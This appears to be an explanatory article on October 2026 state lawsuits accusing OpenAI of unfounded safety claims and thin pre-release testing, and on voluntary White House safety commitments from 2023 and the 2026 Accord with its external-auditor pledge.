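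On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They also accuse it of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, and the states cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack.

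OpenAI has defended itself in general terms. When several states subpoenaed it in June, the company said it took their concerns seriously, would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect its users, according to Fortune.

No court appears to have ruled on any allegations about testing. With Florida's suit, courts in nine states may now consider similar claims, and California has combined many of the private lawsuits into one coordinated proceeding. The judges could disagree about how much of a company's talk about safety is puffery. Companies would learn more about phrases like "rigorously tested" from even one ruling on that question than from the general rules.

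### Two promises to the White House

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included internal and external testing of their AI systems before release. The White House said the commitments would remain in effect until similar regulation came into force. The companies did not commit to any minimum amount of testing.

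OpenAI used this pledge to defend its testing of GPT-4o. Its spokeswoman said the company had run "extensive internal and external" tests to comply with its White House commitments. Her phrase closely follows the pledge but adds "extensive". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their own safety policies.

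Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. NPR reported that they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. This goes further than the 2023 pledge because an auditor of a company's practices could check whether it finished its planned tests before a launch, a job that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors has. But the Accord is also voluntary, and a company could choose an auditor with little experience or give it little access.

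A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still face legal trouble. The eight states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research as part of their case that the company created a false appearance of safety. If a court accepts that argument, a company that signed the Accord and never brought in an auditor could face a similar claim.
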